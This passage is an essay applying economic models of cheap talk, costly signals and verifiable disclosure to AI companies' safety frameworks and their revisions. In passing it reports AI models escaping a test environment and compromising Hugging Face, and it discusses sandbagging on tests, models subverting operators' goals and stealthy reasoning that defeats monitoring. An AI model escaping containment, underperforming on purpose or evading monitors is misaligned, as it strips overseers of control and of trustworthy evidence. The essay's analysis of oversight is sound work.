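A company's leaders may not believe what a passage says, even when the company includes it voluntarily. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the general problem of what a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more and has something to gain. The answer depends mainly on how far their interests differ and how much the speaker would lose by making a false statement.

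### A model of costless talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk, statements that are free to make and that nobody can check or enforce. An informed sender chooses a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and interprets the message with that in mind.

Suppose the sender is an AI company's chief executive and the receiver is a regulator. Let θ be how strongly the regulator would react, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as strongly as possible), if it knew everything the executive knows and believes about the risk. Only the executive knows θ, and the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants its reaction, a, to match θ. The executive wants a somewhat weaker reaction, θ − b, where b is the executive's bias. Both sides know b, and each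 side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the reaction it wanted:

regulator's loss = (a − θ)²

executive's loss = (a − (θ − b))²

If b = 0.1 and the regulator believed any number it heard, an executive with a true value of 0.7 would report 0.6. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1 to every report, so the executive would report 0.5, and so on. The regulator therefore cannot rely on exact reports. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why less precise statements can still carry information. If the regulator distinguishes only a few broad messages, any understatement may be too large to benefit the executive.

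With b = 0.1, at most two messages survive. The executive says "low" when θ is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. A regulator who hears "low" knows only that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.7, so it reacts at the midpoint, 0.35. After "high" it reacts at 0.85. An executive at exactly 0.7 would like a reaction of 0.6, which is equally far from both:

0.60 − 0.35 = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25

Suppose the regulator treats the risk as 0.35 when an executive says "low" and as 0.85 when an executive says "high". An executive who believes the risk is 0.65 wants the regulator to treat it as 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, and so says "low". An executive who believes it is 0.75 wants the regulator to treat it as 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, and so says "high". Neither would gain by lying, so the regulator is right to believe them.

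For any bias b, the cutoff c between the two messages is the risk level at which the executive's preferred reaction, c − b, is halfway between the regulator's two responses, c/2 and (1 + c)/2. Solving for c gives c = 0.5 + 2b. When b reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1, so the executive says "low" whatever the true risk is, and the regulator learns nothing.

| Bias b | Most messages that can survive | Cutoffs between them |
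|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

Crawford and Sobel's main conclusion is that talk can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that, with losses of this form, both sides prefer the more informative outcome. Even the two crude messages at b = 0.1 remove 63% of the regulator's uncertainty, measured as variance, and the executive also does better on average than if the regulator ignored the messages.

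A "high" message is more precise than a "low" one because it covers only 30% of the possibilities. "Low" covers the other 70%, including some that would worry most people. If executives want regulators to react weakly, readers can take a warning as fairly specific, but a reassurance is compatible with almost any level of risk below the point that would prompt a warning.

An executive's statements about risk are also uninformative when the executive wants the same reaction whatever the truth. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant wants the demanding, better-paid post whether or not she can do it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability. The same is true of an executive who wants no regulation under any circumstances. The statements can be informative only if the executive wants a stronger reaction when the danger is greater. Someone who expects a catastrophe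 that could kill their own family has a reason to want that.

Even when the executive's and regulator's interests are close, there is always a second equilibrium, called babbling, in which the regulator ignores the executive, who therefore has no reason to choose words carefully. Farrell and Rabin think this is implausible between people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, but this is less reassuring about a framework than about a conversation, because several departments have usually edited the framework's text.

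### Vague words and rankings

Under the model, even an executive who wanted to be honest might use a broad word, because readers would discount a precise one. But a word is informative only if the company would have chosen a different one had its leaders believed something else.

Much of the vocabulary in frameworks carries no information about how risky a company's next model is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's thresholds mark levels at which models may pose "heightened risk of severe harm", and Amazon's mark capabilities that could cause "significant harm to the public". These phrases define categories, so they would be the same whether the next model was harmless or dangerous.

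Applying such a category to a particular model can carry information. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a level it had never assigned before. OpenAI had been free to conclude otherwise, so the label was informative in the same way as "high" in the example. The label also had practical consequences, because it triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

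Rankings can be informative even when absolute claims are not. Wolitzky describes a result by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh about a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for both goods. But the seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, and if the buyer believes the comparison, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an executive who always wants less regulation might still credibly tell a regulator that cyberattacks worry the company more than biological weapons. This works only if the executive doesn't care which risk the regulator targets. A company that earns most of its money from coding tools might care a great deal, and Wolitzky warns that even small preferences may destroy the result.

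### Which way does an executive's bias run?

The worked example assumed that executives want a weak reaction. This is often plausible with regulators, since rules cost money and slow releases. But an executive may want strict rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Other readers of a framework also reward different statements.

Investors dislike delays and liability, which gives companies a reason to sound calm about risk. But a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also a sign to investors that it is very capable. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. According to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for broad release and gave access to selected technology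 partners so that defenders could get a head start. This decision is consistent with sincere worry, but it also advertised the model to the kind of large customer Anthropic wants.

Recruits and staff who care about safety favor companies that voice alarm about risk, provided the companies act on it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people working on safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI. In August OpenAI paused some work on its models. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and argued that more researchers would have left without it.

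The risk of litigation gives lawyers another reason to keep the text procedural. After an accident, an old warning could help prove in court that the company knew of the danger, and an old reassurance could look misleading.

The invented percentages below illustrate how much this matters. Each row gives the share of executives who would express alarm to a given audience, and the resulting likelihood ratios for the hypothesis that the executive is worried. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the executive is not worried.

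| What the audience rewards | Worried executives who express alarm | Unworried executives who express alarm | Ratio for alarm | Ratio for calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
| Alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Unknown, either equally likely | 60% | 32.5% | 1.8 | 0.59 |

The same warning is four times as strong as evidence when it goes against what the audience rewards. A calm statement is strong evidence that the speaker isn't worried if the audience wants alarm, but weak evidence if the audience wants calm. A published framework reaches all these audiences at once, so the bottom row usually applies, and neither alarm nor calm should change a reader's estimate much.

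In August 2026 Anthropic, traditionally more cautious in public than OpenAI, said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios. These announcements do not show that OpenAI's leaders had become the more worried, because the companies were describing different models and safeguards, and OpenAI had recently suffered the more embarrassing incident. In July it had reported that its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

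### Several audiences reading the same page

Addressing several audiences at once can make a statement more credible, as *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed. In its model there are two possible states of the world and two receivers, each of whom wants to act on the truth. The speaker gains or loses something when each receiver learns the truth instead of being misled. In private, the speaker can be credible to a receiver only if, in both states, the speaker gains when that receiver learns the truth. In public, only the speaker's total gain across both receivers has to be positive in each state.

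Suppose a company loses 2 units if regulators learn that a risk is high, and gains 3 if they learn that it is low. If it spoke only to regulators, it would always claim that the risk is low, so they would not believe it. The table adds a second audience.

| Second audience | Gain from the truth when risk is high | Gain from the truth when risk is low | Totals with regulators included | Can the company be believed in public? |
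|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits drawn by an urgent mission | +3 | −1 | +1 and +2 | Yes, although neither audience would believe it in private |
| Large customers who would discover a lie | +4 | +1 | +2 and +4 | Yes, because of the customers |
| The company's own security staff | +1 | +1 | −1 and +4 | No, although staff would believe it in private |

In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, the case of the recruits is mutual discipline, because the company is tempted to play the risk down to regulators and up to recruits, and in public the two temptations offset each other. The case of the security staff is subversion, because the company would have been honest with them in private but isn't when regulators are also listening. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory test by Battaglini and Makarov, found that adding a second audience changed what senders communicated, and that more information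 got through in games where the theory allowed honest communication.

Under the EU code, the AI Office receives fuller documents than the public does. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and details that could help attackers, but it also removes the other readers who might have kept the company honest. If the company is more candid in the confidential version, it has to be because the regulator can question it and check its answers.

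### Paying to be believed

In the 1970s, Michael Spence described another way to be credible. In his model of the job market, education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing, because able students find it easier to complete. An employer can infer ability from a degree as long as less able students find it too difficult to be worth completing.

Whether a costly precaution reveals a chief executive's beliefs about risk depends on the difference between its cost to a worried executive and its cost to an unworried one, not on the size of the cost. Suppose that delaying a model costs any company $300 million in sales, and that a reputation for caution is worth $200 million. An unworried executive would not delay. A worried one would, because they expect the delay to avoid $150 million in losses from a possible disaster, which reduces its net cost to $150 million. The delay therefore reveals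 worry. If the reputation were worth $400 million, both executives would delay, and an outsider could not tell which one was worried, even though each company had given up $300 million in sales.

A costly signal also doesn't reveal how likely an executive thinks a catastrophe is. The worried executive's expected loss of $150 million could come from a 1.5% chance of losing $10 billion or a 15% chance of losing $1 billion.

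*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will incur a political, reputational or monetary cost if it fails to follow through, and sorts them into four kinds by when the sender incurs that cost. The last column of the table below extends this scheme to safety frameworks.

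| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples in the report | Possible equivalent in a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | A promise not to release a model beyond a threshold |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | A security programme built before any model needs it |
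| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing verification; accounting for the use of AI chips | Monitoring a model for as long as it is in use |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can recover some of it | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Safety research that also improves products |

*Decoding Intentions*, a report co-written by Helen Toner, compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers received the card well, but the report judges it less successful as a signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had led competitors to speed up or circumvent their own safety reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report classifies the lost revenue as an installment cost and concludes that it made Anthropic's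 commitments more credible. The comparison was unflattering to OpenAI, even though Toner sat on its board at the time.

It is reasonable to give more weight to Anthropic's delay of Claude than to a system card, since a company can publish a system card without giving up sales. But outsiders could not see how ready Claude was or how much Anthropic would have earned from it, so they cannot be sure how much the company gave up. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional.

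Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically signal ethical intent only if companies that make such commitments reliably behave better than companies that don't. Rosenstock suggests looking at how easily a company could send a signal without doing the associated work, and at the evidence it produces in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI's new monitoring does fairly well by that standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The company knows whether that expense is real, but outsiders have to take the figure on trust, and a company that wasn't worried about risk might still accept the overhead to reassure customers after a breach.

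### Claims that outsiders can check

A statement can also carry information because evidence can prove it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently studied speakers who can withhold information but can't lie about it. They found that withholding information can reveal as much as disclosing it.

Suppose a test scores a model's danger from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Everyone knows that each company has run it, and an independent evaluator can confirm any published score. If readers assumed that silent companies had the average score, 50, every company below 50 would publish to look safer. The silent companies would then average 75, so every company below 75 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only companies with the worst possible score stay silent, and readers infer that score from their silence.

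Unravelling depends on readers knowing that the company has the information. Suppose only half of all companies have run the test, and nobody can tell which. Companies with scores above about 59 now stay silent, because readers can't distinguish them from companies with nothing to publish. Readers should then infer a score of about 59 from silence instead of 100, which makes silence only mildly bad news. The argument also weakens if publishing is harmful, as it may be when a result would show an attacker what a model can do.

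Most statements about catastrophic risk fall between claims that can be proved and claims that anyone can make without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this middle ground by giving the sender a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Senders in the model want to seem better than they are, so almost all of them exaggerate. Because readers expect this and discount what they are told, even a sender who would rather be truthful has to exaggerate to avoid being underestimated. Readers can still tell apart senders towards the bottom of the scale, but many near the top make the same maximal claims. As the penalty for lying increases, statements approach the truth.

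SB 53 penalizes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If companies want to seem safe, Kartik's result implies that readers can learn more from how much danger companies admit than from how much safety they claim, because several companies may make the same strong claim of safety for models that differ considerably in risk.

No single one of these models fits a whole framework, because a framework mixes several kinds of statement.

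| Part of a framework | Model that fits best | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions about how serious or near a risk is | Cheap talk, with some cost of lying under SB 53 | A little, and more if the opinion goes against the company's interests |
| Order of priority among risks | Cheap talk about rankings | Which risks worry the company most, unless it has a commercial reason to favour one |
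| Descriptions of current safeguards | Costly lying, or verifiable disclosure if auditors have access | What the company does; indirectly, what it thinks worth paying for |
| Test results published under the framework | Verifiable disclosure | What the model can do, and something from missing results |
| Promises to hold back a model | Tying hands | How much the company was prepared to put at stake |
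| Definitions copied from a statute | None | What legislators wanted |

Promises get the most attention from the press and campaigners. Their value as evidence depends on how much a company would lose by breaking them.

### Is breaking a promise expensive enough?

The legal penalty for breaking a safety promise is small, at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Anthropic's revenue at about $5.4 billion a month, based on the annual rate of over $65 billion it reported in July 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Suppose holding back a model for a month would cost 5% of that month's revenue, or $270 million. A company that broke its promise and released the model would gain more than it paid in fines unless the state could prove about 270 violations. Even if only a tenth of that $270 million would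 have been profit, it would take 27 maximum fines to cancel the gain.

Reputational loss could be far larger than a fine. A broken promise that drove away customers worth 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue would cost the company $650 million, and losing a few leading researchers might cost more than any fine. But these losses depend on whether outsiders notice and care, which nobody knows in advance.

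A company therefore gives up little by making a promise, and what it does when a model reaches the threshold is more informative. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September, OpenAI also chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

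Outsiders can learn more from these decisions than from the original promise, because slower development delays revenue in a race against close competitors. The decisions suggest that OpenAI's leaders either took the danger seriously or expected severe consequences for ignoring it. The July breach, the departures, the planned share sale and a federal review of new models all made the second explanation plausible. Toner, who has since left OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She described the aim as giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Whether a company acts by choice or because it has to is crucial for judging what its leaders believe.

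A promise is also weaker when it is made years before it matters. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival, and identifies two problems that also apply to companies. The gains from breaking the promise may grow until they exceed any penalty, so someone who never meant to keep it could make it, wait and then break it. And the people in charge, or their aims, may change. When a company made a pause commitment in 2023, it was much smaller and had less revenue at stake, and its leaders may since have left or changed their minds.

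A company can also rewrite a promise instead of keeping or breaking it, and will tend to choose whichever option costs least. In the example above, keeping the promise costs $270 million. If breaking it would cost $400 million in fines and lost reputation, but rewriting it would cost only $50 million in bad publicity, the company will rewrite it. The strength of a promise therefore depends on the cheaper of the two ways out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria, found that some appeared to have weakened commitments without explaining why. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same month that it slowed Astra to comply with that framework.

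Defenders of frameworks can reply that companies face scrutiny when they rewrite them. Old versions stay available for comparison, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment made the news. SB 53 also requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This gives readers evidence that a private change of mind would not, but the amount of scrutiny depends on timing. A company that weakens a promise while one of its models is close to the threshold invites questions about whether the model prompted the change, whereas one that does so a year earlier, among dozens of other edits, may face almost no scrutiny.

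## What do omissions, hedges and revisions show?

An omission, a hedge or a revision in a safety framework does not by itself show what executives believe, although readers often look to such details for evidence. Each has at least four possible explanations: the leaders think the risk is small, the lawyers want to limit liability, the company's models are too weak for the risk to arise, or the drafters followed a habit or a template.

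### What SaferAI's scores measure

The most detailed assessment of the texts is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards and monitoring) and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it covers it partially, 50% moderately, 75% in substantial detail, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than optional ones.

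| Company | Overall | Governing | Treating | Analysing | Identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
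| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The bottom row gives the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best provision any company has written on each criterion. It scores 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have improved their frameworks substantially by copying from one another. They had the least to copy on risk analysis, because no company states what combination of probability and severity it would accept.

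The frameworks contain almost no safeguards against loss of control. SaferAI scored them on what it calls assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm. The median score was 6%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly described research they were doing or intended to do.

The low score on loss of control is better evidence of the state of the science than of how seriously executives take the risk. SaferAI notes that effective safeguards are still an open research problem, so even an executive who was terrified of the risk would have few proven measures to list. Companies do much better on protecting model weights, where the best score is 74% and they can draw on decades of work on computer security.

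SaferAI also warns that it grades documents, not conduct. A company that made detailed promises and ignored them would therefore score better than one with strong internal practices but a short framework. The choice of what to grade affects the ranking. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42, an Emirati company, came third in SaferAI's ranking with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write.

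### Rival explanations

The scores combine many kinds of text, and four of these could be more direct evidence of what executives believe. The table shows how each could arise whether or not a company's leaders are worried about catastrophic risk.

| Evidence | Belief | Legal liability | Weak models | Drafting habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing risk | Leaders think it negligible | Each listed risk adds duties the company could breach | The company's models are far from posing it | Drafters copied another company's list |
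| A written reason for doubting a risk | Leaders share the doubt | A recorded reason helps to defend the omission | The doubt concerns present models | Staff apply ordinary scientific caution |
| "May" instead of "will" | Leaders don't expect to act | A company can't break an optional promise | Nobody has designed the safeguards yet | The house style hedges everything |
| A clause about competitors' models | Leaders think their own restraint would change little | The clause makes it easier to justify a release | Rivals already offer more capable models | Drafters borrowed the clause |

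### Risks that are missing

The frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 differ widely in how they cover risks from AI autonomy.

| Coverage of risks from AI autonomy | Companies |
|---|---|
| Names loss of control or misalignment | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
| Covers automated AI research or autonomy, but has no separate loss-of-control category | Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
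| Neither | Meta, G42, NVIDIA, Cohere |

The table would give odd results if read as a survey of beliefs. The leaders of Naver, a South Korean internet company, would appear more worried about loss of control than Anthropic's, even though the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined discusses the risk that an AI system might try to subvert its operators' goals and leaves it for later versions to address. OpenAI's place in the middle row also depends partly on classification. METR lists the three main categories in OpenAI's framework, while SaferAI says the same framework tracks several autonomy risks, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests.

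Meta's framework omits loss of control because of a rule about what it may include. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) quotes Meta's requirement that staff be able to identify a causal pathway to a catastrophe and define scenarios along it that they can simulate. Someone at Meta could think loss of control quite likely and still have to leave it out, because nobody had worked out how to simulate it. Meta's leaders chose or accepted that rule, which may indicate how much weight they give to speculative dangers, but not how probable they think loss of control is.

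A company can omit a risk it takes seriously. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised the potential dangers of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Most companies give no such explanation. In SaferAI's study, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they exclude risks.

A company can reasonably leave a risk out of its framework because its models are too weak to pose it, but it doesn't have to. Google DeepMind (2024) set thresholds in its first framework for risks it described as "beyond the reach of present-day models". A company that leaves out a risk for this reason has decided to wait. It may believe that the danger is remote, or that larger companies will reach it first and work out what to do.

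### Doubts that a company puts in writing

Cohere's framework explicitly rejects radiological and nuclear risks, along with autonomy and self-replication, rather than just omitting them. Its stated reason, which SaferAI quotes, is that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack clear threat models.

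Read strictly, this is a criticism of research, not an estimate of danger, and an executive could agree that the studies are poor and still be worried. But executives who privately gave loss of control a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would probably not approve a paragraph dismissing the evidence for it, especially when they could have left the subject out, as most companies did.

The other explanations fit less well. Cohere is not among the five companies that SaferAI counts as leading in model capability, so it could easily have argued that its own models were too weak to pose these risks, but the quoted reason concerns the whole field. Copying is unlikely, since SaferAI reports no similar passage from any other company. Cohere's paragraph is therefore fairly good evidence that whoever approved it was not very worried about autonomous AI when it was published.

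Cohere's framework has the lowest overall score but comes closest to stating beliefs. It rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, and SaferAI gave it the top mark, 75%, for setting priorities by severity and probability. The harms it rates are not mainly catastrophic, but the ratings reveal more about a company's view of probability than the security procedures in frameworks that scored much better.

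### Hedges and distancing

xAI's framework describes loss of control as one of the most salient AI risks "within the public consciousness". The phrase attributes the worry to the public and leaves open whether xAI shares it. The same framework defines a level of harm from misuse that it wants to avoid, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but sets no equivalent for loss of control.

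Somebody at xAI may have regarded loss of control as a popular fear that the company had to address. But xAI made it one of only two main risk categories in February 2025, before any rule required it. xAI also acknowledged in that month's draft, in a passage quoted by Collman and colleagues, that its plans for evaluating and mitigating loss of control were "not yet fully developed". The limit could be missing because staff didn't know how to set one.

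Hedges are more informative when they apply to one risk than when they appear throughout a document. By August 2025 xAI had written "may" into its provisions on sharing information with outside testers, notifying law enforcement and shutting systems down. A lawyer asked to reduce the company's exposure would make such changes everywhere, whatever the leaders thought of any particular risk.

Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, hedged more selectively. It described its section on misalignment as "illustrative only" and set no criteria for when that risk would be acceptable, on the grounds that the approach was still at an early stage. It also called its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory, yet it still gave a recommended level of security and criteria for acceptable risk there. Immaturity alone therefore can't explain why the two risks were treated differently, and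 neither can the EU code, since it names both manipulation and loss of control.

The section describes a rather alarming level of stealthy reasoning, at which staff can't rule out a model's "significantly undermining human control" even when they monitor its outputs. Google DeepMind offered no safeguard for that level, only research in progress. Disbelief is one possible explanation. Another is that researchers who took the danger seriously may have written the description, and lawyers may have added the disclaimer because the company had nothing firm to promise.

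Some wording may come from a template rather than from a company's executives or lawyers. METR (2025) has released a public-domain model framework, based mainly on the EU code, with example language and placeholders for companies to fill in. Any phrase a company copies from such a template, including a hedge, is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe.

### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks allow a company to consider what other companies have already released. They do so at different stages.

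| Company | How it judges whether a model is dangerous | How competitors can affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For biological and chemical weapons, help to novices beyond the tools available in 2021 | It can judge its safeguards relative to competitors' practices |
| Google DeepMind | For misuse, added harm compared with a world without generative AI | Similar models with few safeguards count in favour of release |
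| Meta | Whether the model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario | A rival's equally capable model can keep Meta's below the threshold |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed baselines, so a rival's release can't make their models seem less capable. Either company could still conclude that a model was dangerous but that releasing it would add little to the danger. Meta's test can prevent it from concluding that a model is dangerous at all, because the model must uniquely enable the scenario, and it doesn't if another company's model already enables it.

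In version 3.0, Google DeepMind reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". SaferAI reports that version 2.0 had no such provision. SaferAI also quotes a blunter phrase, about using marginal risk "to justify deployment decisions", that doesn't appear in version 3.0. The April 2026 version keeps the provision.

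These clauses make a decision to release a model weaker evidence of what executives believe. Suppose rivals' models are already available. A worried executive puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack using AI at 5%, rising to 5.2% if the company releases its own model. An unworried executive puts it at 0.1%, rising to 0.12%. If the company refused to release any model while the total risk was above 1%, only the unworried executive would release. If the company considered only the risk it added, and accepted up to half a percentage point, both would.

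The example also shows why SaferAI worries about companies weakening their standards collectively. If ten companies each added 0.2 points, the total would rise by 2 points without any of them exceeding its limit. The Frontier Model Forum has argued, by contrast, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

Such a clause doesn't distinguish worried leaders from unworried ones either, because a worried leader may think that holding back alone would achieve nothing, and an unworried one may want to avoid delay. Google DeepMind does treat one risk differently. Its list of factors for assessing safeguards on models that could automate AI research leaves out rivals' models. There is a practical reason for this, so it needn't show special concern. A would-be attacker can switch to a rival's model, so one more model adds little risk,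 but a rival's model does nothing to make automated research inside Google safer.

### Google DeepMind's revisions

In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind said version 2.0 set out "stronger security protocols on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The next two versions changed the framework's wording and scope.

| Subject | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
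|---|---|---|---|
| AI that undermines human control | "Exploratory" section on deceptive alignment | "Illustrative only" section on misalignment | A formal level that triggers periodic risk assessments |
| Automated AI research | Treated as a kind of misuse | A category of its own | Combined with misalignment |
| Review of safeguards | Before general release | For automated research, also before large-scale internal use | For automated research and misalignment, also before high-risk internal use |
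| Faster AI progress | For example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates" | Unchanged |
| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One, in general terms | Unchanged |
| Updates to safety cases | "Will" happen | "May" happen if deemed necessary | "May" happen as a result of monitoring |
| Reviewing bodies | Three named councils | Unnamed "governance function" | Unnamed |

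SaferAI considers version 3.0 of Google's framework weaker because its thresholds are vaguer, updates are optional and the names of the councils are missing. That version listed the dates of earlier versions but had no change log. The most important change was the removal of the threshold figure of twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, because outsiders could have used it to argue that Google had crossed its own threshold.

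Reduced concern does not explain the whole revision well, because version 3.0 also became stricter. Collman and colleagues had criticised version 2.0 for classing automated AI research as misuse. They thought the main danger was that the leading companies would themselves build something nobody could control, which safeguards against outside users can't prevent. Version 3.0 moved automated AI research out of the misuse category, described the capability as a possible sign that models could undermine human control, and required a review before large-scale internal use. Leaders who had stopped worrying would have had little reason to make these changes. A better explanation is that technical staff widened the scope while somebody else removed details that could be used against the company.

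The absence of council names from the framework is probably a drafting choice too, because senior oversight did exist in 2026. In a report on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) named a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior management and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Version 3.1, which came with a change log, introduced "tracked" levels for significant harms below the severe ones. It also raised the recommended security for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* described the update as an improvement overall.

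The most interesting change in 3.1 is its treatment of misalignment. The new tracked level has almost the same definition as the first of the two illustrative levels in 3.0. Both describe a model stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company can't rule out its undermining human control. In 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it "may" monitor the reasoning of such a model in high-stakes internal use. In 3.1, it promised to apply safeguards such as this monitoring if it found the remaining risk from internal use unacceptable. Only this risk moved from an illustration to a working procedure, and such a selective change could reflect greater concern.

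But the law is at least as good an explanation. SB 53 came into force between the two versions, and its ten topics include risks from internal use. More capable models may also have made the subject urgent. By October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed on them.

Google DeepMind's change log omits the removal of the second illustrative level, for models whose stealth would defeat monitoring. It also omits the deletion of the word "reliably." In version 3.0, the company believed its process could "reliably prevent" the deployment of models that posed unacceptable risks, but in 3.1 it claimed only that the process could "prevent" it. Someone at the company may have become less sure of the safeguards. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements had also taken effect by then, and that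 would have been reason enough for a lawyer to delete the word.

### xAI's revision

xAI called its February 2025 text a first draft, intended for future models that it was not yet developing, and planned an update within three months. The update came in August. SaferAI's comparison found that xAI had dropped its commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards and now offered only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. The draft had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, and the August text read "we may notify". xAI also removed specific capability thresholds, some of which its Grok 4 model had exceeded in July. SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes.

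The change in the document's status explains the edits more simply than a change in belief does, though xAI's leaders may have become less worried in those six months. In February the promises applied to models that didn't exist yet. By August they would have applied to products the company was selling, and keeping them would have taken time and money. A leader could have approved every edit without changing their view of the danger.

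Explanations from the companies would help distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons with recent versions of its policy, so readers can find every edit without comparing the texts themselves. But these comparisons show only what changed, not why, and any reason a company publishes is also a statement it chose to make.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

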